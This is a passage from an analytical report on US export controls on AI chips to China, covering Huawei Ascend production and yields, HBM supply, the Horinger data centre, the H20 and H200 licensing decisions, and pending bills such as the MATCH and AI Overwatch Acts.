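The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. An EUV machine, with 13.5-nanometre light and a numerical aperture of 0.33, can in theory reach 10 nanometres. The "7-nanometre" label on a chip is not a measurement, and the finest wires on such a chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres.

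Without EUV, SMIC has to use multipatterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn, fitting each between the lines already printed. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment or dust contamination. Tom's Hardware cites a JPMorgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for a similar process.

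SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030, because SMIC's next process should increase density by only 20 percent and China probably won't have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

Defects do more damage to big dies than to small ones. If they fall at random, the yield, meaning the share of dies that work, is

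yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70 percent of them work. That implies one defect for every 384 square millimetres. At the same rate, the two Ascend dies would do much worse:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
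| Phone chip | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |

The 70 percent is an assumption, and SMIC doesn't publish its yields. But the result for the 910C is close to the 20 percent that CSIS heard from industry sources in early 2025.

### Why Huawei's new chip is slower on paper

Huawei's main AI chip in 2024 was the 910B. The 910C, which went into mass production in early 2025, combines two 910Bs in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The 910C was the best Ascend of 2025, though Huawei built it largely from stockpiles of foreign dies and memory. The 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, depends much more on SMIC.

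The 950 does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 does 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.505 H100e. The 910C cannot work directly with 8-bit numbers, so it is compared at 16 bits, where it has 0.76 of the H100's speed. By this measure, the new 950 has a third less computing power than the 910C it replaces.

The yield figures help explain why Huawei accepted this. Each chip needs two working dies, so a wafer yields about seven 910Cs, with a combined compute of 5.4 H100e, or 25 of the 950s, with a combined 12.8 H100e. The smaller dies therefore more than double the compute per wafer, provided that SMIC's newer process has no more defects than its older one, which may be optimistic. The 950 also supports 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which suit running trained models, but the H100e measure doesn't account for this.

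The 950 comes in two versions with the same dies. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has no HBM, for reading prompts, and the 950DT for writing answers. The 950DT reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, somewhat faster than an H100. If it sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, then per dollar it offers about as much memory speed as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000, but less than a third of the arithmetic. So for a company that mostly runs models for users, Huawei's chips are less of a handicap than their H100e figures suggest.

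### Turning a year's output into H100e

Multiplying Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for each model by the chip's speed gives the total:

| Chip | Number | H100e each | H100e in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | | 868,000 |

Epoch AI's own median is 880,000. Epoch puts Nvidia's 2026 production at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, so Nvidia makes four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as fast.

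The 800,000 or so chips Huawei made in 2025 were equivalent to roughly 550,000 H100s, assuming the mix that Patel and colleagues forecast for that year and counting a 910B as half a 910C. Huawei's output of computing power will therefore grow by about 60 percent in 2026, much less than its output of chips will.

The estimate for 2026 could easily be too high. Some of it depends on smuggled memory, without which the total in the table falls to about 714,000 H100e. It also includes 320,000 of the 950DT, which Huawei planned to release only in the fourth quarter. Before the year began, people familiar with Huawei's plans put the supply of Ascend dies for 2026 at up to 1.6 million, including stocks, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At two dies per chip, that is enough for only 800,000 chips. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that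 the company expects to ship 1.5 million, so Huawei may have raised its target since.

Huawei's expected revenue raises similar doubts. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips this year. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that averages $8,000 each, which looks low if the better model costs close to $20,000. Huawei may be charging less than Epoch AI thinks, making fewer chips, or keeping many for its own data centres.

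Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's, so none of this changes the comparison much.

### Memory limits the number of chips

SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. The 950s in the table need 2.1 million working dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. At 51 working dies per wafer, that takes roughly 52,000 wafers, less than one month of SMIC's expected capacity for advanced chips in 2026. At half that yield, it would take less than two months. Patel and colleagues add that Huawei is building its own factories, some of them outside the export controls.

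High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Ascend production. To make it, a manufacturer grinds memory dies thin, stacks them and connects them with vertical copper channels, and one bad die can spoil a stack. The Chinese memory maker CXMT devoted only 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that if the HBM stockpile were gone and none were smuggled in, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

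Huawei's memory shortage will matter less over time. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips get 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, for a gap in total compute of nearly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap should fall to 11-fold and the gap in compute per gigabyte should rise to 9-fold, for a total gap of about 100-fold. Huawei's slower chips would then hold it back almost as much as its lack of memory.

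Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be an enormous increase, but still less than Nvidia makes in 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, saying that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but judging by Epoch AI's numbers, this exaggerates the gap. A hundred times Huawei's 2025 output would be about 55 million H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce even in 2028.

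Huawei's original roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for a year later, with performance doubling each time. On that schedule, the 970 would roughly match Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 came out. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September 2026. It includes a cluster of 15,488 chips with 120 exaflops, or 120 billion billion operations a second. If that figure is for 4-bit operations, each chip would be almost four times as fast as a 950, or about twice as fast as the old roadmap promised for the 960. Huawei would have to get nearly all of that gain from larger dies or more dies per package, since the 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950.

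After that, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and expects to reach the Ascend line in 2030. The technique suits China because most of the machines that bond the layers are not under export control. But a stacked chip works only if both of its dies work. At the defect rate used above, about half of stacked phone chips would work, compared with about 1 percent of stacks made from dies of 800 square millimetres. Nvidia plans to stack denser dies two years before Huawei expects to stack Ascend chips.

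### Linking more chips together

Huawei already makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks with optical links, while Nvidia's comparable NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the Huawei system has 292 H100e, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's. Huawei therefore uses more than five times as many chips to get 1.6 times the computing power.

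A large group of connected chips is very useful for a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's, because each chip holds only a few experts and has more memory left for conversations. Each message between chips is small, so the slower links matter less.

Huawei's next step, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and connects 8,192 chips. In an NVL72 or a CloudMatrix, every chip can send data at full speed to any other at the same time. Huawei cannot build a network like that for thousands of chips, so the SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, then 16 racks in a pod, then eight pods. Traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much congestion slows the system.

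### The Horinger data centre

One of the largest sites for these chips is in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the site's capacity, mostly from satellite images. AI chips produce so much heat that the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers below can use. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but one zone has so few cooling towers that it is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

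That left four buildings, including three in operation, where blurred colours in the images showed that cooling fans were turning. Cottier and Bye assumed that these three were filled with the chips Huawei was selling when each one opened, allowing four months for installation. They estimated 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

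Horinger has about 7 percent as much computing power as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or between 3 and 12 percent across the whole range of estimates. This comparison is uncertain because satellite images do not show the chips. If Huawei left racks empty or used many older 910Bs, the true figure would be lower.

Horinger is about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024, when Google held the record with 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. The record has doubled every seven months since, so a 14-fold gap corresponds to about 27 months. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger than Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none near the size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, an increase of about three quarters in a year and a half. The world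 record would grow about sixfold in that time at its recent pace.

The site also gives an idea of how much electricity Huawei's approach uses. Its computers use an estimated 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An Nvidia NVL72 rack uses roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. Horinger's figure includes some equipment that the rack's does not, so the real difference is probably a little less than threefold. The next building, which will use the 950DT, will add 135 megawatts for 37,000 H100e, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e.

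China can supply the extra power these chips need. At Horinger's ratio, all the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts, about the output of two large power stations. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) singles out the country's huge expansion of electricity supply. Abundant power makes inefficient chips tolerable, but it does not help a company that cannot get enough of them.

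### What runs on Ascend

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Much of the difficulty of training on Ascends comes from CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, which is years less mature. In another analysis, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

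Running finished models has gone better. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance at inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. That is less than the 76 percent expected from its arithmetic speed, but the researchers thought hand-written code could improve it. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

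Inference tolerates chip failures better than training does. If a chip fails during inference, the operator can send the request to another chip. In training, thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks, and a fault in one can stop them all. DeepSeek's statement is good evidence that the 950 works in daily use, but it doesn't show that the problems with R2 are solved.

The boldest claim about training comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether this is technically plausible. That many chips would certainly have enough computing power. If they were as fast as 910Cs and ran at 40 percent of their maximum, they could do 10²⁵ operations in about eight days. If they were half as fast and ran half as efficiently, it would take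 a month. It is less certain that Meituan could keep all 50,000 working together on immature software. If it did, R2 failed because that software was at an early stage, not because of a lasting barrier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* is consistent with this, since it describes Chinese chips as already serving popular models and beginning to train them.

### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

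Critics of the controls argue that Washington gave Huawei its customers. Tom's Hardware reports Jensen Huang as saying that Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China, an estimated 95 percent in 2022, has "dropped to zero". He presumably meant legal sales, and Beijing caused part of the fall by turning away chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. Even so, Chinese companies now hold most of a market that was almost entirely Nvidia's.

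Huawei's customers may help it more by exposing problems in its software than by the revenue they bring. Nvidia's CUDA software became good partly because the best AI laboratories kept running into its limits and Nvidia kept fixing them. Chinese laboratories that cannot buy Nvidia's chips are now running into the limits of CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Epoch AI, which is generally sceptical of Huawei's prospects, thinks this could improve the chips' real performance faster than their specifications suggest. Without the controls, few laboratories would have put up with Huawei's software long enough to help improve it.

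China's ambition to build its own chips predates the controls of 2022, but American pressure pushed Huawei's manufacturing into China. Defenders of the controls argue that China was going to develop a domestic substitute anyway. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei introduced the first Ascend 910 in 2019. The 910 offers only limited support for their argument, because TSMC made it, using EUV machines, according to notes by the engineer Glenn Lockwood. Huawei was content to have its design made in Taiwan and turned to SMIC only after losing TSMC in 2020.

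A bigger problem for the critics is that Huawei can't make enough AI chips to meet demand in China, and has shelved plans to sell them abroad as a result, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A protected market would help if Huawei struggled to find buyers, but its trouble is getting enough memory, and it would be much better off if it could still buy that from Samsung and SK Hynix, as it did until the end of 2024.

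The lack of EUV machines limits how good each Ascend chip can be but not how many Huawei can make in 2026, though defenders of the machine controls often suggest otherwise. SMIC has enough equipment to make many more Ascend dies than Huawei can package. Restrictions on memory do limit the number, as do controls on some of the machines that etch and fill the vertical channels in HBM.

The controls have probably made China more self-sufficient in AI chips but left it with less computing power than it would have had. Without the controls, Huawei would be selling faster chips made by TSMC with Korean memory, and China would be better supplied but more dependent on foreign companies. Whether the critics are right depends on the 2030s, when China may be producing many times as much memory and might have built its own EUV machines. China is still not fully self-sufficient. SMIC and CXMT depend on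 foreign companies for some chemicals and materials that have only one supplier, according to SemiAnalysis.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking machines. American companies may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can because their governments allow it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap.

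The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would ban sales of key chipmaking machines to all of China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. A countrywide ban would have stopped SiEn and Pensun from buying the machines that SMIC later took over. The bill would also bar both sales to, and servicing at, factories that make advanced chips. It gives allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, and the administration could extend that deadline once by 90 days. If they refuse, the Commerce Department would have to impose the rules on their companies, claiming authority over any machine that contains American technology. No future president could drop these controls without Congress's approval.

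ChinaTalk is rightly cautious about some experts' prediction that SMIC's foreign machines would stop working within a year without servicing. The engineers who look after ASML's machines in China are mostly Chinese, and SMIC could hire them. Parts would be harder to get, especially the lasers that produce the light, though a Beijing company makes some and unauthorised dealers sell others. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already nearly good enough for advanced chips, but if SMIC's ASML lithography machines failed, China would have nothing to replace them with.

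The bill's servicing provision also matters because it is the only part that affects machines SMIC already owns. A ban on new sales would come after years of stockpiling, and the bill's timetable would give Chinese companies up to eight more months to buy.

European governments want the bill stopped. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the Dutch government insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies export. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Beijing had denounced the legislation in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

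The House and Senate versions of the MATCH Act date from April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the House version. The act is tied to the annual defence bill, which Congress wants to pass before the end of the year. But Democratic senator Ruben Gallego has said the act is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue against the act.

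## The H20 and H200 decisions: a restriction loosened, refused and partly restored

Congress wants tighter rules for chipmaking machines, but the Trump administration has repeatedly changed its rules for the chips themselves. In 2025 it blocked sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again, and then agreed to license the H200, which is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at the arithmetic used in training. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying either chip.

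| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 |
| July 2025 | Washington starts granting H20 licences |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS begins reviewing H200 applications case by case |
| 11 May 2026 | BIS has approved hundreds of thousands of chips, with none shipped |
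| August 2026 | The first H200 deliveries under Chinese import licences become public |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping |
| 3 December 2026 | Senate leaders clear the AI Overwatch Act for the defence bill |

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia (2025) told investors that the April licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed, or a combination of the two. The October 2023 thresholds had not covered either feature, which is why the H20 ran models so well. Officials said they feared the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which may already have happened. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity, quotes a group that accused Tencent of putting H20s into a data centre for training a large model, probably in violation of the existing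 limits on supercomputers.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose a further $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter, according to Fortune (2025), which would bring the lost sales to $10.5 billion by the end of July.

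At an assumed price of $12,000 each, $10.5 billion would have bought 875,000 H20s. These would have been equivalent to about 131,000 H100s for training, but more than a million for inference (running models), where memory speed matters most. The ban therefore mattered much more for inference than for training.

In July the administration changed its mind, for reasons that had little to do with chips. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked its return to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August the administration announced that it would take 15 percent of the proceeds from H20 sales to China. Later that month Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the government had still not published a regulation to put this into effect (Fortune, 2025). A few Chinese customers had licences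 by then, but Nvidia had not sold a single H20 to China that quarter. According to Fortune, Kress thought sales could reach $5 billion the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, but they did not ease.

### The H200 offer

On 8 December 2025, Trump offered to allow exports of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the offer into a rule with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before then, BIS would normally have refused a licence for either chip. Under the rule, it would consider each application on its merits if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

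The new TPP limit is nearly nine times the 2,400 that Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under. It is just high enough to cover both chips. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and the MI325X has about 20,900.

Under the rule, a company's total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The company must certify that the exports will not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. BIS would still normally refuse exports to Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a buyer in Shenzhen would have a better chance of approval than its own subsidiary in Malaysia.

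The testing requirement also helps explain how the government could collect its share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip that must be tested in an American laboratory has to be imported first. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of such chips. Nvidia would presumably have to pay it before sending the chips on to China (Covington, 2026).

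### Why Beijing turned the chips away

On 31 July 2025, within weeks of the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that China was also "rejecting" the H200 (note in Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In May 2026 Kress told investors that Nvidia had yet to earn any revenue from its H200 licences and did not know whether China would allow any imports (CEOInterviews, *Colette Kress on China export controls*).

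Beijing refused the chips even though China was short of compute and its laboratories wanted them. The laboratories were renting Nvidia hardware abroad and paying smugglers up to twice the normal price. A laboratory needs the best chips it can get this year, while Beijing also wants a domestic chip industry that Washington cannot shut off.

Beijing had reasons to be cautious about the offers. Washington had just cut off the H20 without warning, so a company that built its data centres around the H200 could expect the same. Lutnick had also told CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to the Financial Times, and it also gave them a clear reason to refuse. The worry about back doors may have been partly a pretext, but it was not absurd, because Congress was considering a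 bill to make exported chips report their location.

Beijing also gave up less than it seemed to by refusing the chips, because Chinese companies could still train models on rented American chips in Southeast Asia. Protecting the domestic market from American chips gave those companies a reason to work through the faults in Huawei's software.

By August 2026 Beijing had moved from refusing the H200 to rationing it. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under case-by-case import licences (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that this meant keeping the chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

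Low Chinese imports in 2025 and 2026 are poor evidence of what American controls achieved, because part of the shortage was Beijing's choice. Both sides in Washington had assumed that China would buy whatever it was allowed to, and both overestimated how much a licence would change. Supporters of sales expected the chips to keep Chinese developers dependent, while opponents counted every licence as a gain for China.

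### The disputed licences

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). On 19 November Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records, using a power in export law that lets Congress publish confidential applications. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives much larger figures for licensing, with 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved.

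Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences. Together the four account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

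Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times found their offices empty. Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales to either firm. But in every application, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", which applicants have an obvious interest in doing.

Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. BIS replied that several agencies consult on its decisions. The reply does not contradict the report, since an official can consult an agency and then overrule it.

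Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, defended the process by pointing out that BIS approved only about one chip in four. That is a weak defence, because BIS's own rule capped the number it could approve. In January *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, estimated that the rule would let China buy about 900,000 chips. If that is roughly right, applicants had asked for nearly four times the maximum, and BIS licensed almost all the chips it could.

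Far fewer chips arrived than were licensed. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that the first shipments made up less than 1 percent of a quarter's data-centre revenue of $89 billion. In the next quarter Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, and then stopped. Kress, standing in as chief executive, announced this on 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, the two quarters' sales come to roughly 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the number licensed.

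### What the chips would add

An H200 counts as one H100e because it does arithmetic as fast as an H100. If smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100e in total. The delay formula used earlier gives a rough estimate of how many months of delay the H200s would remove, assuming that Chinese laboratories used the same proportion of the extra compute for training as before.

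| | Added H100e | Increase in China's total | Reduction in lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably delivered | 100,000 | 5% | about a week |
| Licensed | 880,000 | 44% | 1.7 months |
| Requested | 3.4 million | 170% | 4.6 months |

These figures treat every chip as an H200. AMD's MI325X is about a third faster, so the two lower rows would be higher if some of the chips were MI325Xs. The measure also understates how useful an H200 is for running models, because the H200 reads memory more than 40 percent faster than an H100.

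The shipments are "a rounding error", as Rasgon called them, for Nvidia, because even the full number of licensed chips comes to less than 4 percent of the computing power it makes in 2026. But that full number also matches all the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. The effect on individual companies can also be larger than the average. Tencent's 150,000 chips would have nearly twice the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China.

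Opponents of the sales were right that the licences covered much of what China lacks most, but the damage was slight, largely because Beijing and then Nvidia held the chips back.

### The case for selling

*NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025) reports that Nvidia's managers put the Chinese market at $50 billion. Supporters of sales argue that this money would pay for research and keep American chips ahead. But Nvidia can afford its research without it. The company made an adjusted operating profit of $137 billion in the year to January 2026, with almost no sales of AI chips to China after April 2025. In the quarter when it did sell H200s to China, they brought in 2 percent of its $115.8 billion in revenue.

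The argument about software is better. Jensen Huang says Chinese chip companies are doing well because Nvidia had to give up the market to them (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*). Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing for CUDA and have less reason to help Huawei fix its software. This could matter a lot in the 2030s if Huawei can make chips in large numbers by then.

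For now, though, Huawei sells every chip it can make, so Chinese companies would mostly use H200s alongside Ascends rather than in place of them. To take customers away from Huawei, Nvidia would have to sell enough chips to satisfy the whole Chinese market, which would end the shortage that the controls exist to create. Smaller sales would preserve the shortage but would not keep most developers on American software. Neither the 50 percent cap nor the choice of chip solves this problem.

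Choosing the H200 over the H20 made this worse. At the prices assumed here, a dollar spent on H200s buys about three times as much training compute as one spent on H20s. If Washington wanted revenue and loyal developers while giving up as little of its training lead as possible, the H20 was the better chip to sell. But the H20 has only a fifth of the arithmetic speed of Huawei's 910C, so by late 2025 it would have been hard to sell to anyone training models. The H200 was the weakest chip in Nvidia's main range that could clearly outperform Huawei's best.

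Chip restrictions also have some value in bargaining, since Washington can lift one in return for something it needs. It is hard to tell what it gained by allowing H20 sales again. In October 2025, three months after that decision, Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths, then suspended them within weeks as part of a wider truce. Lifting a restriction is also less useful as a concession if the other government doesn't want the goods. And once Beijing learns that chip controls are negotiable, it has a reason to create new disputes and ask for more.

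### Holding a policy for years

Restricting a rival's access to computing power takes years to open up a large gap in AI capability. But the US banned H20 sales to China and allowed them again within about three months, and five months later it offered to allow sales of the H200, a much better chip.

One reason the policy has shifted is that the president can change it almost alone. BIS issued the January rule without public comment, under the same kind of exemption that let it move quickly in 2022. Another reason is that the government wants other things, including a trade deal, a share of the revenue and a healthy Nvidia. If all the licensed chips had sold at $25,000 each, they would have brought in $22 billion, and the government's 25 percent share would have been $5.5 billion.

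Nvidia has a strong incentive to keep lobbying against limits on chip sales. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier bill on chip sales, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that the company had spent $5 million opposing his legislation. That is a tiny sum compared with $22 billion of sales. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies were lobbying again in September 2026 to soften the next defence bill.

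Washington's wavering also weakens its case with other governments. It is asking the Dutch government to accept limits on ASML's business in China after licensing the sale of hundreds of thousands of American chips to Chinese buyers.

Kessler's answer, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), is that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". He is right in principle. The revision of October 2023 and the H20 ban both changed earlier policy and corrected real mistakes. There is also a technical case for the H200 decision. By December 2025 Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, and Huawei's 910C had three quarters of the H200's arithmetic speed. A government could reasonably decide to keep China one generation behind and compete with Huawei for the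 rest of the market.

But that is the sliding scale Jake Sullivan abandoned in 2022. The Trump administration never explained how large a lead it now wanted or what would make it tighten the rules again. The H20's return in July 2025 is even harder to defend as a response to new facts, because nothing about the chip had changed since April.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is trying to make the policy harder to reverse. Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act is one of the three bills that Tim Scott cleared on 3 December, and Huang now says he supports it. AI export controls were still contentious in September, when Trump met Xi Jinping and leading Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure Trump (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

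The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would not ban the H200, but it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The notice to Congress would itself be a real change, because in 2026 the public learned the details of the H200 licences only six months after BIS approved them. How often Congress could stop a sale would depend on how many votes it needed, and particularly on whether the president could veto its decision.

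The ban on Blackwell is firmer but short. If it became law in December 2026 and wasn't extended, it would expire in mid-2028. If Nvidia's chips kept improving at the usual pace, its best chip would by then be about twice as fast as today's, and the company could argue for selling Blackwell as it did for the H200.

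## How far behind Chinese AI is and how much of that the controls explain

At the end of 2025 China had between 8 and 9 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The shortage of compute is large enough to explain the whole lag. But China would probably have had less compute than the United States even without the controls, so they can account for only part of the lag.

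### China's share of the world's compute

Figures in Epoch AI's study of smuggling imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100e of chips by the end of 2025. The chips in publicly alleged smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of that stock. The median estimate for all smuggling, 660,000 H100e, is about 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million.

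| | H100e | Share of China's total | Share of the world's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | 1,200,000 | 65% | 5.5% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 35% | 3% |
| Total | 1,860,000 | 100% | 8.5% |

Smuggling raised China's stock of AI compute by 55 percent but added only three percentage points to its share of the world's stock. xAI, one of several leading American laboratories, had about as much compute as smugglers had brought into China. China's share of the world's stock would be about 7 percent at the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and about 13 percent at the high end.

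These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Moonshot reportedly sought a lease in Europe for 20,000 to 28,000 H100 equivalents. One lease of that size would barely change the national total, but a few dozen would raise it by half.

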